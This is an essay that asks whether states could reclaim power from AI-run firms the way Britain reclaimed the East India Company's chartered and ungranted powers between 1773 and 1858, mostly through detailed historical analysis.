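# Granted and ungranted power: would states be able to take power back from AI-run entities as they did from chartered companies?

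## Why would it matter that nobody granted an AI-run entity its power?

A chartered company was a trading company that a state created by a charter, which usually gave it a monopoly over some trade and sometimes powers of government. The best-known example is the English (later British) East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600. By 1803 the Company had an army of about 200,000 men in India, and in the following decades it governed most of the subcontinent. The British state took over its territories in 1858. Writers on technology now cite this history, some of them as evidence that a state can bring a very powerful private body back under control.

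An AI-run firm could gain power comparable to the East India Company's without any government granting it. Suppose AI systems make all the main decisions at a firm that plans freight, clears payments and maintains software. It sells these services to ports, banks and hospitals under ordinary contracts and charges less than anyone else. After ten years, its customers have closed the departments that used to do this work, and the country cannot easily do without the firm. No official has granted it any power, so a government that thinks it too powerful has no charter to revoke. This difference matters only if the East India Company's charter played a part in how Britain took back the Company's powers.

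### Terms

A grant is an act by which a state gives a power or status to a named holder, or to anyone who meets set conditions. A driving licence is a grant of the second kind. Elizabeth I's grant of 31 December 1600, which created the East India Company, went to named holders, the Earl of Cumberland and 215 knights, aldermen and merchants, whose names appear in the official calendar of state papers at British History Online. A charter is the document that makes a grant to a company and sets out its powers, their limits and often how long they last. The 1600 charter let the Company export up to £30,000 in foreign coin or bullion on each voyage, provided that the Mint had first coined at least £6,000 of it.

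Sovereign powers are powers that states normally keep for themselves, such as taxing, judging, coining money, making treaties and waging war. The Company did all five in India, as the historian William Dalrymple recounts in an August 2026 New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next.

Delegated power is power that a state confers on another body, which exercises it under the state's authority. Parliament described the East India Company's power this way in 1773, when the preamble to *An Act For Establishing Certain Regulations* (Fordham University) referred to the "powers and authorities granted by charters" to the Company. According to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*, the state in effect leased political control of the Indian territories to the Company for £40,000 every two years.

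Ungranted power is the ability to direct what others do, gained through wealth, contracts, dependence or influence without a specific state grant. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) similarly describes an AI firm's power over a state as the ability to influence, constrain or enable what the state does. Dalrymple's essay gives the example of Starlink, the satellite network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which Ukraine's forces came to depend on for drones, artillery correction and frontline communications. In 2022 Musk declined to enable coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly thwarted a Ukrainian naval drone operation. No state had granted SpaceX the power to decide where Ukraine could attack.

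Revocation is the legal withdrawal of a grant by the authority that made it or by that authority's successor. For example, a period text at Linguistic DNA records that in February 1692 (1693 in the modern calendar) the House of Commons resolved to ask the King to dissolve the Company on three years' warning, "according to the Power reserved in their Charter". Reclaiming power is a wider term that covers any lawful means by which a state takes over or ends a private body's power, including nationalisation or a forced break-up.

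An AI-run entity is an organisation in which AI systems make the main decisions, whoever owns it and whether or not it is incorporated. The freight and payments firm above is one. The "automated company" in a bill before Argentina's Congress might become another, although CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that the bill requires a human administrator. OpenAI and Google are not AI-run entities because people direct them, however much AI they build or use.

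### The argument

The case for worrying about the missing charter runs as follows.

1. Chartered companies held their sovereign powers by grant from a state.
2. A state can revoke what it has granted.
3. States recovered the companies' powers because they could revoke them.
4. AI-run entities would hold their power without any such grant.
5. The recovery of the companies' powers is therefore no assurance that states could recover power from AI-run entities.

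The historical claim that the companies held their powers by grant is less certain than it looks. Dalrymple writes that the charter authorised the Company from the start to found colonies and wage war. But the calendar's summary of the 1600 charter lists no right to make war, although it is detailed enough to include the six ships, six pinnaces and 500 mariners that the Company could send out each year. It lists rights to trade, to buy land, and to make "reasonable laws" and punish offenders by fine or imprisonment. The Company also drew authority from the Mughal emperor, and at times it claimed to hold power in its own right.

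The claim that a state can revoke what it has granted is a legal one. In the words of a Harper's essay (2024) on the patronage of James I, "what the king could grant he could take away." In 1603, for example, Sir Walter Raleigh lost his liberty and most of his lands and titles. A courtier's titles were easier to revoke than a company's charter, however. In the charter of 1600, the Crown limited its own freedom to withdraw by accepting a fixed term, a period of notice and a condition for ending the grant early. Even with a legal right to revoke a charter, a state may be unable to enforce the revocation against a company with its own army.

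Most of the argument depends on the claim that states recovered the powers because they could revoke them. That claim is also historical, but it is about causes. Britain could decline to renew the company's charter, but it had other advantages too. Its legislature had authority over the company, which was headquartered in London, it had its own armed forces, and the company was in debt and had asked it for a bailout. If those other advantages explain the recovery, a state facing an AI-run entity would lose little by not having a charter to revoke, but it would have to ask whether it still had the other advantages.

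The claim that AI-run entities would hold no grant is a prediction about how they will acquire power, but it also depends on a legal question. An entity that registers as a company receives at least a legal status from the state, and people could dispute whether that status is the kind of grant the argument requires.

The argument concludes only that history gives no reassurance that states could take power back from AI-run entities, not that they would fail. A mistake in the first premise could even strengthen the case that they would succeed. If the Company held much of its power without any British grant, and Britain took that power anyway, then the precedent already includes a state taking ungranted power.

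### What a grant may give a state

A grant can help a state in three separate ways when it wants power back, and the charter of 1600 shows all of them.

A grant gives the state a legal ground for taking the power back. If the charter did "not appear profitable to the crown and realm", the Crown could end it on two years' notice, without showing that the Company had broken any law. A government with no grant to withdraw would need to prove a breach of the general law or pass a new law, which it might have to defend in court.

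With a grant, the state may also know who holds the power and what written terms bind them. The charter named Sir Thomas Smythe as first governor and twenty-four members, called "committees", to direct the voyages. The Company had to elect these officers every July, and each had to take an oath of fidelity. The Crown therefore knew whom to summon and could judge their conduct against the charter. The freight and payments firm's power would lie in thousands of separate contracts, mostly with private customers. A government might not know how far the firm's influence extended until it tried to do without the firm.

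The last is a date when the terms lapse or must be renewed. Elizabeth granted the privilege for fifteen years and promised another fifteen if it proved profitable. Parliament later extended the charter for only twenty years at a time, and according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*, the renewals from 1793 onwards successively reduced the Company's commercial rights and monopolies. Under a fixed term, the holder must ask for renewal, and the privilege ends if the legislature does nothing. Commercial contracts expire too, but a customer with no other supplier will normally renew.

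A state can have some of these without the others. For instance, a perpetual charter has a named holder and written terms but no end date. None of the three gives the state any force or guarantees that ministers will want to use what they have.

### The East India Company, 1600 to 1874

The dates that matter most for the comparison are these.

- 1600: Elizabeth I charters the Company and gives it a monopoly of English trade with the East Indies.
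- 1757: The Company wins control of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey. Bengali bankers had paid it more than £4 million to unseat the Nawab, according to Lowy Institute's *Original corporate raiders*, a review of Dalrymple's history of the Company.
- 1765: The Mughal emperor grants the Company the diwani, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Some accounts date Company rule from this year and others from 1757 or 1773, as the study guide Vajiram and Ravi's *Acts and Regulations under East India Company* notes.
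- 1773: Parliament lends the Company £1.4 million and passes the Regulating Act, which creates the post of governor-general, with a council of four.
- 1784: Pitt's India Act sets up the Board of Control, a committee of six government appointees.
- 1813: Parliament renews the charter and asserts the Crown's sovereignty over all the Company's territories.
- 1833: Parliament abolishes the Company's last monopoly, the China tea trade, and gives the Board of Control full authority over the Company.
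- 1858: After the uprising of 1857, the Crown takes over the Company's territories and army.
- 1874: The Company ceases to exist, under an Act that Parliament had passed the year before.

### Who draws the comparison today

Dalrymple's essay is the most prominent recent use of this history. He compares the Company with SpaceX. At its height in the 1820s, the Company controlled about three-quarters of the tonnage carried between Europe and Asia, while SpaceX's share of everything put into orbit rose from below 10 per cent in 2014 to around three-quarters in 2025. He also compares the political influence of the Company, whose shares were held by about 40 per cent of members of Parliament, with that of the biggest technology firms, which spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. He accepts that today's firms have neither standing armies nor conquered territory.

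In his passage on Starlink, Dalrymple writes that the Company's directors also decided on war and peace from a London office, but "charter and Crown at least stood behind them". Musk, in his view, answers only to a share price and his own convictions. Dalrymple therefore sees the difference between granted and ungranted power and counts it against the modern firms.

Dalrymple still holds that states can master corporations. He argues that the tools to do so exist and that governments lack the nerve to use them. Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* fairly reported the essay as a guide for legislators. Dalrymple credits legislation with bringing the Company under control and says little about the power to revoke its charter. He also cites Beijing's treatment of the technology company Alibaba, a case that involved no royal charter. On his account,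 the causal premise in the argument above is probably false. But he also counts 85 years, a famine, a bankruptcy and a colonial uprising before Parliament controlled the Company.

*The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is about countries' dependence on frontier AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. These countries use the models without being able to audit, replicate or refuse them. The paper describes a "Dependency Erosion Pipeline" in which technical reliance gives the laboratories the power to set norms, and countries eventually lose "cognitive sovereignty". It compares this to the Company's path from trade to de facto government. It proposes fairer access to computing power, compulsory transparency about how models behave, and guarantees that a country can switch to another supplier.

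The countries in that paper are in a position like Bengal's, while Dalrymple is mainly concerned with the United States, whose position is more like Britain's. Britain, which took back the Company's powers in 1858, had chartered the Company and housed its headquarters. The people the Company ruled did not get those powers back. A country that merely buys services from a foreign AI-run entity therefore could not rely on even the British precedent.

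Both works concern companies led by people, as does The Week's cover story on technology firms as colonisers, *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025). Singh and Reuel also write about companies led by people, and cite the Company as an early case of a private body with state-like powers. None of these works describes an organisation in which AI systems make the main decisions. A government would face some different problems with such an organisation.

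The first question is whom to hold responsible. Edward Thurlow, who presided over the trial of the Company's former governor-general Warren Hastings in 1788, complained that corporations "have neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned". The Company's officers could be punished, however, and Parliament put Hastings on trial, although he was acquitted after seven years. With an AI-run entity, there may be no person who made the decision. Pessarini, in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, quotes the lawyer Pablo Serdán as saying that even where a human being is registered as responsible, it is hard to prove malice or negligence if algorithms made the choice.

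A government can also put pressure on human directors through their fear of prison or disgrace, or their desire for a peerage. An AI system may respond to none of these, so a government would have to act on the entity's owners, if it has any, or on its assets and suppliers. The Company's personal ties to the governing class made its directors easier to pressure, but they also gave the Company friends in Parliament.

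Finally, a state that takes over an entity needs someone to run it. In 1858 the Crown could take over the Company's army because soldiers and officers could serve a new employer. A government that took over an AI-run entity would need the AI systems to work under its direction, or people who could do their work. In the freight and payments example, the firm's customers had closed the departments where such people worked.

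## How much of the East India Company's power came from the British state?

The British state gave the East India Company its legal existence, its monopoly against other English merchants, and its authority to raise troops and govern settlements. But most of the land and revenue that made the Company a ruler came from grants by Indian rulers, purchases, and conquest.

Even a single power could have two sources. The Crown authorised the Company to mint money in 1677, according to a study of the Company's own records (Srivastava 2022, *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*). But the Company also needed permission from the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal to set up a mint at Calcutta, which he gave in 1757.

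Historians call this arrangement layered sovereignty, meaning that several authorities hold powers of government in the same place and none is clearly supreme. Between 1500 and 1800, European rulers granted some of their sovereign powers to ship captains, towns, governors and trading companies. The French jurist Jean Bodin argued in 1576 that a ruler could not share sovereignty with subjects, and Thomas Hobbes took a similar view in the next century, but Srivastava treats their doctrine as a proposed remedy for disorder.

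The table sorts the Company's main powers by source. It leaves out Parliament's general ability to pass new laws, which did not depend on any charter clause.

| Source | Date | Power | Who could lawfully withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crown | 1600 | Monopoly of English trade with the East Indies; making laws and punishing offenders | The Crown, on two years' notice, if the charter did not profit the realm |
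| Crown | 1661 | Raising forces; making war and peace with non-Christians | The Crown, on three years' warning, if the charter did not profit the realm |
| Crown | 1669 | Ownership and government of Bombay | The Crown, on the same terms, for the government; the Company regarded the land as its own property |
| Crown | 1677 | Coining money for use in India | The Crown, on the same terms |
| Crown and Parliament | 1698 | Trading rights of a rival company, which later merged with the old one | Parliament, on three years' notice after September 1711 and repayment of a £2 million loan |
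| Mughal emperor | 1717 | Licence to trade | The emperor |
| Indian rulers | 1757–65 | Land around Calcutta and Madras and on the east coast | The ruler who granted it, if anyone; British law officers treated the soil as the Company's property |
| Mughal emperor | 1765 | The diwani of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa | The emperor, although he had made the appointment perpetual |
| Purchase | Before 1702 | Forts, trading posts and adjoining land | Nobody, as owner; local rulers kept the sovereignty |
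| Conquest | From 1757 | Territory taken in war | The Crown, which according to its law officers owned all new conquests |

### What the Crown granted

It is uncertain when the Crown first granted the Company the power to make war. Srivastava reads the charter of 1600 as already allowing the Company to wage war with the Crown's ships, although the official calendar's summary lists no such right. The charter of 1661 is clearer. It allowed the Company to send out warships, men and ammunition for its defence, choose its own commanders, and make peace or war with non-Christian peoples.

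Charles II received Bombay from the king of Portugal as part of a dowry and granted it to the Company in 1669. According to the Company's own account, printed in Hansard in 1813, he made the Company "true and absolute lords and proprietors" of the island but kept his sovereignty over its inhabitants. He granted the Company St Helena on similar terms in 1674, after his forces had retaken it from the Dutch.

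The Crown's grants helped the Company most against other English people. In 1682 it sued Thomas Sandys, an "interloper", the Company's term for a merchant who traded with Asia without its licence. The Admiralty had stopped his ship on the Thames. In *East India Company v. Sandys* (1683–84), Sandys did not deny that he meant to sail east. He argued that the Admiralty had authority only on the high seas, that the common law allowed any subject to trade, and that a charter for a monopoly was void in itself.

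The Company replied that it, not the Crown, maintained the forts, forces and diplomacy that made trade with Asia possible. Sandys's lawyers countered that these powers made the Company a sort of republic and altered the constitution of England.

The Lord Chief Justice, Jeffreys, found for the Company, but on grounds that favoured the Crown. In the passages that Srivastava quotes, Jeffreys held that the King had sole power over the trade, as over war and peace, and could end a trade by declaring war even if Parliament had established it. On this view, any power the Company had against Sandys was delegated. But Jeffreys also cited the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius and observed that the Company had possessed the trade for nearly a hundred years, and "that possession will in time give a right". A right based on long possession doesn't depend on a grant. If courts had developed this remark into a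 rule, the Crown's power to revoke would have weakened the longer it left the Company alone.

English courts also had little power over what the Company did in Asia. In *The Government of India*, Ilbert (1922) describes the case of Skinner, a merchant who sent a ship east in 1657. The Company's agents seized the ship and its goods, assaulted him in his warehouse on Sumatra, and drove him out of it and off a small island called Barella. The Crown tried several times to get the Company to compensate him, but failed. In 1665 the King asked the twelve judges whether any court could help. They answered that the ordinary courts could give Skinner relief for the assault and the goods, but not for the warehouse or the island.

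### What Indian rulers granted

In India, the Company's monopoly bound only the King's subjects. To trade there, the Company needed permission from the Mughal emperor and his officials, which it could lose. After William III chartered a rival English company in 1698, the rival's agents used their influence with Mughal ministers to have the old Company's principal officers at Surat imprisoned for several seasons, and the Company's business there stopped. The directors told this story in their 1813 petition, printed in Hansard, as an example of how wholly European trade had depended on the will of Indian rulers.

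But depending on Mughal grants also helped the Company evade English authority. Srivastava, citing the historian Philip Stern, reports that the directors told their servants in India to take each imperial order or agreement in the name of the Company only, not the English nation. Stern explains that the directors wanted to confirm that jurisdiction in Asia lay with the Company's government, not England's. About two years after the Sandys judgment, the directors held that the sovereignty of Crown and Parliament extended no farther than England, Wales and the town of Berwick-upon-Tweed.

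The Company's directors thought they needed revenue as well as a royal charter to hold power in India. The charter could keep rivals such as Sandys out of the trade, but it did not provide money for a garrison. In 1689 the directors wrote to their council in Bombay that revenue must make the Company a nation in India. Without it, they said, they were only a large number of interlopers united by the King's charter, fit to trade only where nobody powerful cared to stop them.

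### Was Bengal a conquest or a grant?

The Company acquired Bengal, its largest source of revenue, after military victories but held it under a Mughal grant. British lawyers had already drawn a legal distinction between conquests and grants.

In 1756 the nawab of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured Calcutta. That October the Company asked the King to let it keep whatever its forces took from his enemies or the Company's, since it would struggle to maintain its armies without this right. The attorney-general, Charles Pratt, and the solicitor-general, Charles Yorke, advised the King on the request in two opinions of 1757, which Govind quotes in *Royal Prerogative, the British Empire in India and the Jurisprudence of Plunder*. In August, after the Company and a royal fleet had retaken Calcutta, they advised that the town should return to the Company but that every newly conquered place belonged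 to the King.

On 24 December they considered places that the Company had acquired by treaty or by grant from the emperor or other Indian rulers. The Company needed no royal letters patent, the formal document of a Crown grant, for these places, because the Indian grant itself made it owner of the soil. The King was still sovereign over the settlements and the English subjects who lived in them.

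Under the two opinions, the King had sovereignty over land the Company gained by either conquest or grant, but he owned only the conquered land. The Company therefore had good reason to hold land by an Indian ruler's grant, even where its army had left the ruler unable to refuse. Govind believes that the law officers wanted to deny the Company any authority of its own to conquer and make peace. In January 1758, however, the Crown gave much of that authority back by charter. According to Ilbert, the Company could now cede or restore conquered Indian territory by treaty, and it needed the Crown's licence only for places taken from the subjects of a European power.

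The most valuable of the Indian grants was the diwani, the office in charge of a province's finances. Robert Clive, who had commanded the Company's army at Plassey in 1757, returned to Bengal as governor in 1765, the year after the Company won again at Buxar. That August, the emperor Shah Alam II granted the Company the diwani of Bengal. The Company received the revenues and maintained the army. The nawab kept control of criminal justice, and Indian officials continued to collect the taxes until 1772.

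Ilbert calls the arrangement "the fiction of a grant", which gave Clive the substance of territorial power without the name. Clive himself wrote in 1765 that the Company must become nawabs "in Fact, if not in Name". He told the directors that a nominal nawab would serve as cover, since other Europeans might refuse to pay revenue to a Company that openly claimed to rule. Srivastava concludes that the Company acquired Bengal by conquest, whereas it held Bombay by grant. *Inheriting Empire* (Nadeau, 2023) also treats the diwani as a result of Plassey and Buxar, but emphasises what the Company inherited through it, including much of the emperor's diplomatic power and his power to make kings.

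Even if the grant was a fiction, it had legal effects. Under *Regulation XXXVII* of 1793, the government in Bengal used the date of the Company's "accession to the dewanny" to decide which older land grants to honour. It continued earlier rulers' hereditary grants if they were made before that date and the holders had taken possession by then. The diwani also made it harder for the British state to claim Bengal, because members of Parliament inquiring in 1767 into who was entitled to the province had to deal with the fact that the emperor, not the Crown, had granted it.

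### The Company's own account in 1813

On 22 February 1813 the House of Commons received the Company's petition to keep its government of India and its trade. The petition, as recorded in Hansard, lists the Company's possessions by date and grantor. They include the twenty-four parganas near Calcutta (from the nawab of Bengal in 1757), Masulipatam and its districts (from the ruler of the Deccan in 1759), the land around Madras (from the nawab of Arcot in 1763), and the Northern Circars and the diwani (both from the emperor in 1765). The directors said they had obtained all of these by purchase, by payments of money, or by services and other good consideration to the grantors, and none by conquest.

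This may well be accurate for the early forts and trading posts. For Bengal, it describes the paperwork correctly but gives a misleading picture of events. The nawab who handed over the twenty-four parganas was Mir Jafar. The Company had used its army to put him on the throne after Plassey that same year, which may have been one of the "services" in question. The emperor made his "free gift" of the diwani less than a year after the Company won the battle of Buxar.

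Near the end of the petition, the directors departed from this claim. They expressed a strong hope that the law would recognise their property even in places "acquired by conquest under the powers of peace and war lawfully exercised by them". The two statements are not strictly inconsistent, because the earlier one covered a list that stopped at 1765 and the Company had fought many wars since. But the later statement conflicts with the law officers' advice of 1757 that conquests belonged to the King. The directors claimed ownership of the land however they had acquired it, and they wanted many millions of pounds in reimbursement if the public took possession.

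In the same petition, the Company traced its property to Indian rulers but its right to govern to the Crown. It said that until 1773 it had governed its settlements and acquisitions in India "by virtue of the powers of government which they derived from their charters". The Company had an interest in both claims, since owners could demand compensation and lawful governors could justify their wars. If both were true, Britain could have withdrawn the Company's right to govern unilaterally, but the lands and revenues would have raised a separate question of property.

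### Did the Company think that its power was its own?

A body that accepts that its power is on loan may give it up more readily than one that believes the power is its own. To find out which view the Company took, Srivastava used the records of 16,740 meetings of its directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. She photographed the minutes of 14,400 meetings in the British Library and got the rest from a commercial digital collection. Software could not read the handwriting, so she skimmed the directors' minutes by eye, sometimes using the Company's own indexes. She read in full the minutes of 600 special sessions of the shareholders, who had to approve every charter.

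Srivastava looked through the directors' minutes for mentions of "rights" and votes about them, because the Company's leaders used that word when they made claims about their jurisdiction and status. She explains in an online appendix that she got the idea from the shareholders' sessions. Searching for "sovereignty" would have missed most of the relevant material, since the word was not yet in settled use. She counted each agenda item about rights as one discussion. If directors and shareholders met on the same day, she counted the two sessions separately.

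Her published chart covers 1750 to 1775. Discussions rise around peace agreements with the French in 1753 and 1765 and with the Dutch company in 1761, and again after the diwani. They peak in 1773, when Parliament passed the Regulating Act. The numbers are small. The chart's scale stops at 40 a year, even though the directors met three times a week.

Srivastava concludes that after the conquest of Bengal, the Company stopped treating its power as a privilege delegated by Crown and Parliament and began to claim it as its own right. She attributes the change to peace negotiations with French, Dutch and Indian powers, in which Company officials had to state what the Company was entitled to and came to believe it. Letters between London and India took about five months each way, so the officials had great freedom. In 1769 Clive told Parliament that the Company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous,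 fruitful country" and did not mention any grant. In the same year the Crown asked the Company to give a royal naval commander a vote in its councils in India. The directors allowed him a share in decisions on war and peace only when the King's own forces were involved.

The count can show when and how often the directors put their rights on the agenda, but not where they thought those rights came from. In 1773 Parliament was about to limit the Company's control of its own government in India. Directors who believed the Crown had only lent them their powers would have had just as much reason to discuss them as directors who believed the powers were the Company's own. The minutes record decisions and correspondence, not speeches, so they omit most disagreement among the directors.

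Srivastava's method may also have raised some of the peaks. She decided beforehand to read the minutes more closely in the months before charter renewals and new regulation, and the years she lists include 1753, 1761 and 1773. However, she reports that these searches did not always find the richest discussions. The chart begins in 1750, so it cannot show whether the directors talked less about their rights in the seventeenth century. According to a review in Reviews in History, Stern's book *The Company-State* (2011) shows that the Company was concerned with sovereignty long before Plassey.

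The evidence that the directors changed their view is in the wording of the documents. In 1698 they had petitioned Parliament to protect their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". In their petitions against the reforms of the early 1770s they spoke only of rights. But Srivastava acknowledges that they still based these rights on the charter, and they later returned to the older vocabulary. In 1783 they complained that a new bill would strip them of their "rights and privileges", and in 1813 they wrote of privileges "entrusted" to them.

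Her quotation from the governor-general, Warren Hastings, is also ambiguous. Hastings wrote that no Act of Parliament had given the Company its sovereignty over Benares, a territory up the Ganges from Bengal. He said that an Indian ruler had ceded it, and that its rights were those of Mughal law and custom. He denied that the power came from Britain, but he still described it as granted by someone.

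In the documents Srivastava quotes, the Company's leaders were more willing after Plassey to deny that Parliament could take their powers away. They cited the charter, the emperor or their own conquests as the source of those powers, depending on whom they were arguing with. This supports a weaker claim than the one in her summary for ProMarket, where she writes that the data show that the Company viewed itself as sovereign after the conquest of Bengal.

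### Could the Crown simply revoke what it had granted?

Stern disputes the premise that the state could revoke what it had granted to the early Company. In a passage that Srivastava quotes, he writes that the Company's sovereign grants "could not simply be revoked by either the crown or parliament" and did not oblige it to serve either.

The charters are compatible with Stern's claim if the stress falls on "simply". The petition in Hansard acknowledges that all the charters from James I to William and Mary would become void on three years' warning if their continuance did not profit the realm. *The Government of India* records the same clause in three charters that came before the one of 1698. The Crown therefore could not dismiss the Company at will, because it had to meet that condition and then wait three years. After 1698 Parliament also had to repay the very large sum of £2 million that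 the new company's subscribers had lent the state before it could end the grant. Under an Act of 1793, notice could end only the exclusive trade and not the corporation itself.

The Crown sometimes changed the terms by agreement. The French capture of Madras in 1746 interrupted the town's corporation, which operated under a charter of 1726. According to Ilbert, the Company surrendered that charter and received a new one in 1753. An AM Digital catalogue entry describes the deed by which the Company surrendered to George II its earlier grants of courts and military powers.

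A state can revoke a grant on the terms the grant sets, but otherwise it must negotiate or legislate. It can revoke only its own grants. If the Crown had cancelled every British charter in 1770, the emperor's appointment of the Company as diwan would have stood, and so would its purchases and the land titles it held from Indian rulers. The Company would still have been paying an army of about 30,000 men.

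Cancelling the charter would still have hurt the Company. Its officers needed British law to command British troops, and an Act of 1754 set the penalties for mutiny and desertion in its forces. The Company would also have lost the monopoly it used to keep other British merchants out of India. The British grants were only part of the Company's power, but much of the rest would have been harder to use without them.

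Stern's description also fits the seventeenth century better than the late eighteenth. In 1773 the House of Commons resolved that the Company's military and civil powers belonged "of right" to the state. Edmund Burke, leading the prosecution at Hastings's trial, argued that Parliament had never delegated absolute dominion to anyone and that the Company was at most a subordinate sovereign. Srivastava thinks British politicians adopted this stricter doctrine partly because the Company had begun to claim sovereignty for itself. If she is right, the rule that a state may always recall the powers it has lent was not fully in force when the Company received its charters, and British politicians established it during their dispute with the Company, after the Company had become a ruler.

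## What did the charter contribute when Britain took the Company's powers back?

Britain took the government of India from the East India Company in stages, without revoking its charter. Parliament regulated the Company's government from 1773, got the Company's consent in 1833 to hold its territories in trust for the Crown, and ended the trust in 1858. The charter helped because the Company had to ask Parliament to renew its trading privileges every twenty years, and because it gave ministers an organised body in London through which they could govern India.

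Parliament could justify its measures on three grounds, only the first of which depended on a grant of power. It could argue that the British state had granted the Company's powers and could therefore limit or withdraw them. It could claim sovereignty over whatever British subjects acquired abroad, whether or not they had a charter. Or it could rely on its ordinary power to make laws for a corporation whose directors met in London.

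### The claim to Bengal, 1767 to 1784

The dispute began over money. In 1767, according to Srivastava, the directors accepted that the public could share in the Company's trading profits, but not in the revenues of Bengal, which the emperor had granted to the Company two years earlier. Lord Chatham, who led the government, claimed that the Crown had the legal right to the new territories.

At this first step, Parliament relied on a bargain and did not decide whose claim to the revenue was right. The Company agreed to pay £400,000 a year, and the state did not press its claim. Within three years the Company could not afford the payments. The preamble to the *East India Company Act 1793* describes the 1767 measure as establishing "an Agreement for the Payment of a certain Annual Sum for a limited Time". In their 1813 petition, recorded in Hansard, the directors told the Commons that this and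 later agreements had left both sides' claims as they were.

In 1773 John Burgoyne, a member of Parliament, moved that all territory acquired by British subjects belonged to the Crown, and the Commons agreed by a wide margin. A further resolution extended the state's claim to the Company's forces, treaties, money and powers of government. Because Burgoyne's principle depended on who had acquired the territory, it would have applied equally to British merchants without a charter. It also went further than the law officers' advice of 1757, under which the Company could own land that Indian rulers granted to it. But a resolution of the Commons does not change the law, and the Company continued to hold Bengal.

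The prime minister, Lord North, did not press the point when he drafted the Regulating Act that year. He needed the Company to recover, because its monopoly was the main means of bringing Indian revenue to Britain. The Act's preamble described the Company's powers as granted by charters, so here Parliament did treat the charter as the source of the authority it was regulating. Parliament also had a loan to offer. The directors said they would rather refuse the money than accept the terms, but they were in no position to refuse it.

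The directors objected most to losing control over appointments, which they called "their undoubted legal right". Letters to India were so slow that much of the directors' power lay in choosing who would make decisions there. Under the Act, ministers saw the Company's correspondence about revenue and government, and the Crown could set up a supreme court in Calcutta.

Regulation did not give Parliament control of the Company's officials in India. In June 1782, nine years after the Regulating Act, Parliament called on the directors to remove Warren Hastings, the governor-general and head of British government in India, for imprisoning the raja of Benares. The directors agreed in August but decided in October to keep him, because he was doing well in a war and they thought it a bad time to weaken his authority.

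Pitt's India Act of 1784 dealt with this weakness. Its full title refers to "the British possessions in India", which leaves open whether they belonged to the Crown or to the Company. The Act put the Company's government under the Board of Control. According to the 1813 petition, the directors could send no orders about government or revenue without the Board's agreement, and when the Board wanted secrecy about war, peace or negotiations with Indian rulers, it sent its own orders through a committee of three directors, who had no discretion and whose colleagues did not see the orders.

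Ministers could therefore direct a war in India without owning any territory there. They controlled the letters the directors sent from London, and officials in India were used to obeying them. Ministers were mainly exercising jurisdiction over a London corporation. Under the Act of 1793, Parliament even made the Company pay for its own supervision, up to £5,000 a year for the commissioners' salaries and £11,000 for their staff and expenses.

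### Renewal dates and notice

The 1793 Act renewed the Company's monopoly for twenty years from 1 March 1794. To end it, Parliament had to give three years' notice and pay the Company whatever the public then owed it. Parliament could give notice only after 1 March 1811. The Speaker of the House of Commons gave notice that the monopoly would end on 10 April 1814, so he must have given it by April 1811, within about six weeks of the first permitted date.

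The Company's opponents had three years' notice in which to organise. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* for 3 June 1813 lists twenty-six petitions, from places as far apart as Wisbech, Kilkenny and Brechin, asking for clauses in "the new charter" that would let missionaries work in India. Merchants from ports outside London wanted a share of the trade. One member blamed the Company's poor results on its monopoly and on "the union of the characters of sovereign and merchant". He said that critics had made the same objections at the last renewal and that much had happened since to strengthen them.

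Between renewals, the fixed term protected the Company, because the state had little leverage until the expiry date was close. In April 1800 Henry Dundas, the minister for India, proposed to the directors that private merchants in India be free to use Indian ships for their trade with Britain. The directors opposed him until 1802, when they accepted a compromise that left private trade under many restrictions. In 1813 a member recalled this as an important concession, because the Company had twelve years of its term left at the time.

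In 1793 Parliament left the territories in the Company's possession for the same twenty years as its monopoly, but "without Prejudice to the Claims of the Publick or of the said Company". If Parliament had let the term run out and done nothing more, the monopoly would have ended, but it is much less clear that the Crown would have gained Bengal. The Company would still have been a corporation with an army, possession of the land and an undecided claim to own it. To take Bengal, Parliament would have needed a new law or a court ruling.

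The table compares the main measures with the renewal dates.

| Year | What changed | Was a term running out? | What Parliament mainly relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1767 | The Company paid £400,000 a year and kept the revenues of Bengal | No | A bargain over rival claims |
| 1773 | Ministers saw the Company's correspondence; Parliament created the post of governor-general | No | The charter, and the Company's need for a loan |
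| 1784 | The Board of Control directed the Company's government | No | Jurisdiction over the directors in London |
| 1793 | The Company kept its monopoly and territories for twenty years | Yes | The power to renew; neither side gave up its claim |
| 1813 | The Company lost its monopoly of trade with India; Parliament asserted the Crown's sovereignty | Yes | The power to renew, and a claim of sovereignty |
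| 1833 | The Company lost the China trade and held its territories in trust | Yes | The Company's consent |
| 1853 | The trust continued with no end date | Yes | The trust |
| 1858 | The Crown took over the government | No | The trust |

The three acts that did most to take control of government in India from the Company all came between charter renewals. A financial crisis led to the act of 1773, years of inquiry into war and abuse led to the act of 1784, and an uprising led to the act of 1858. At the renewals, Parliament dealt mostly with the Company's trade and with legal title to its territory. Because the charter had an expiry date, Parliament had to return to these questions even without an emergency.

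### From possession to trust, 1813 to 1858

In the Act of 1813, which renewed the Company's privileges, Parliament described the Crown's sovereignty over the Company's territories as undoubted. But this was a general claim that did not depend on the charter, and it left the question of property open. On the law officers' view of 1757, the Company could accept the Crown's sovereignty and still ask to be paid for its land.

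Parliament settled that question in the *Government of India Act, 1833*. Its title refers to "His Majesty's Indian Territories" and describes the measure as an "Arrangement" with the Company. According to the preamble, the Company had consented to place its rights and property at Parliament's disposal. The Company would go on governing until 30 April 1854, but it now held the territories in trust, for the benefit of the Crown.

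This measure matters most for the question of ungranted power. Britain could not revoke the Company's Mughal grants, but once the Company consented to the trust, how it had acquired its possessions no longer mattered.

The charter probably helped produce that consent. The Company's term was about to end, and it wanted to go on governing India. It could offer to give up its claim to own the territories, which Parliament could not easily have taken without a legal fight. In return, Parliament could grant a new term, which it was free to withhold. But Parliament also guaranteed the shareholders a dividend from Indian revenues, and they might have accepted that even if the charter had not been about to expire.

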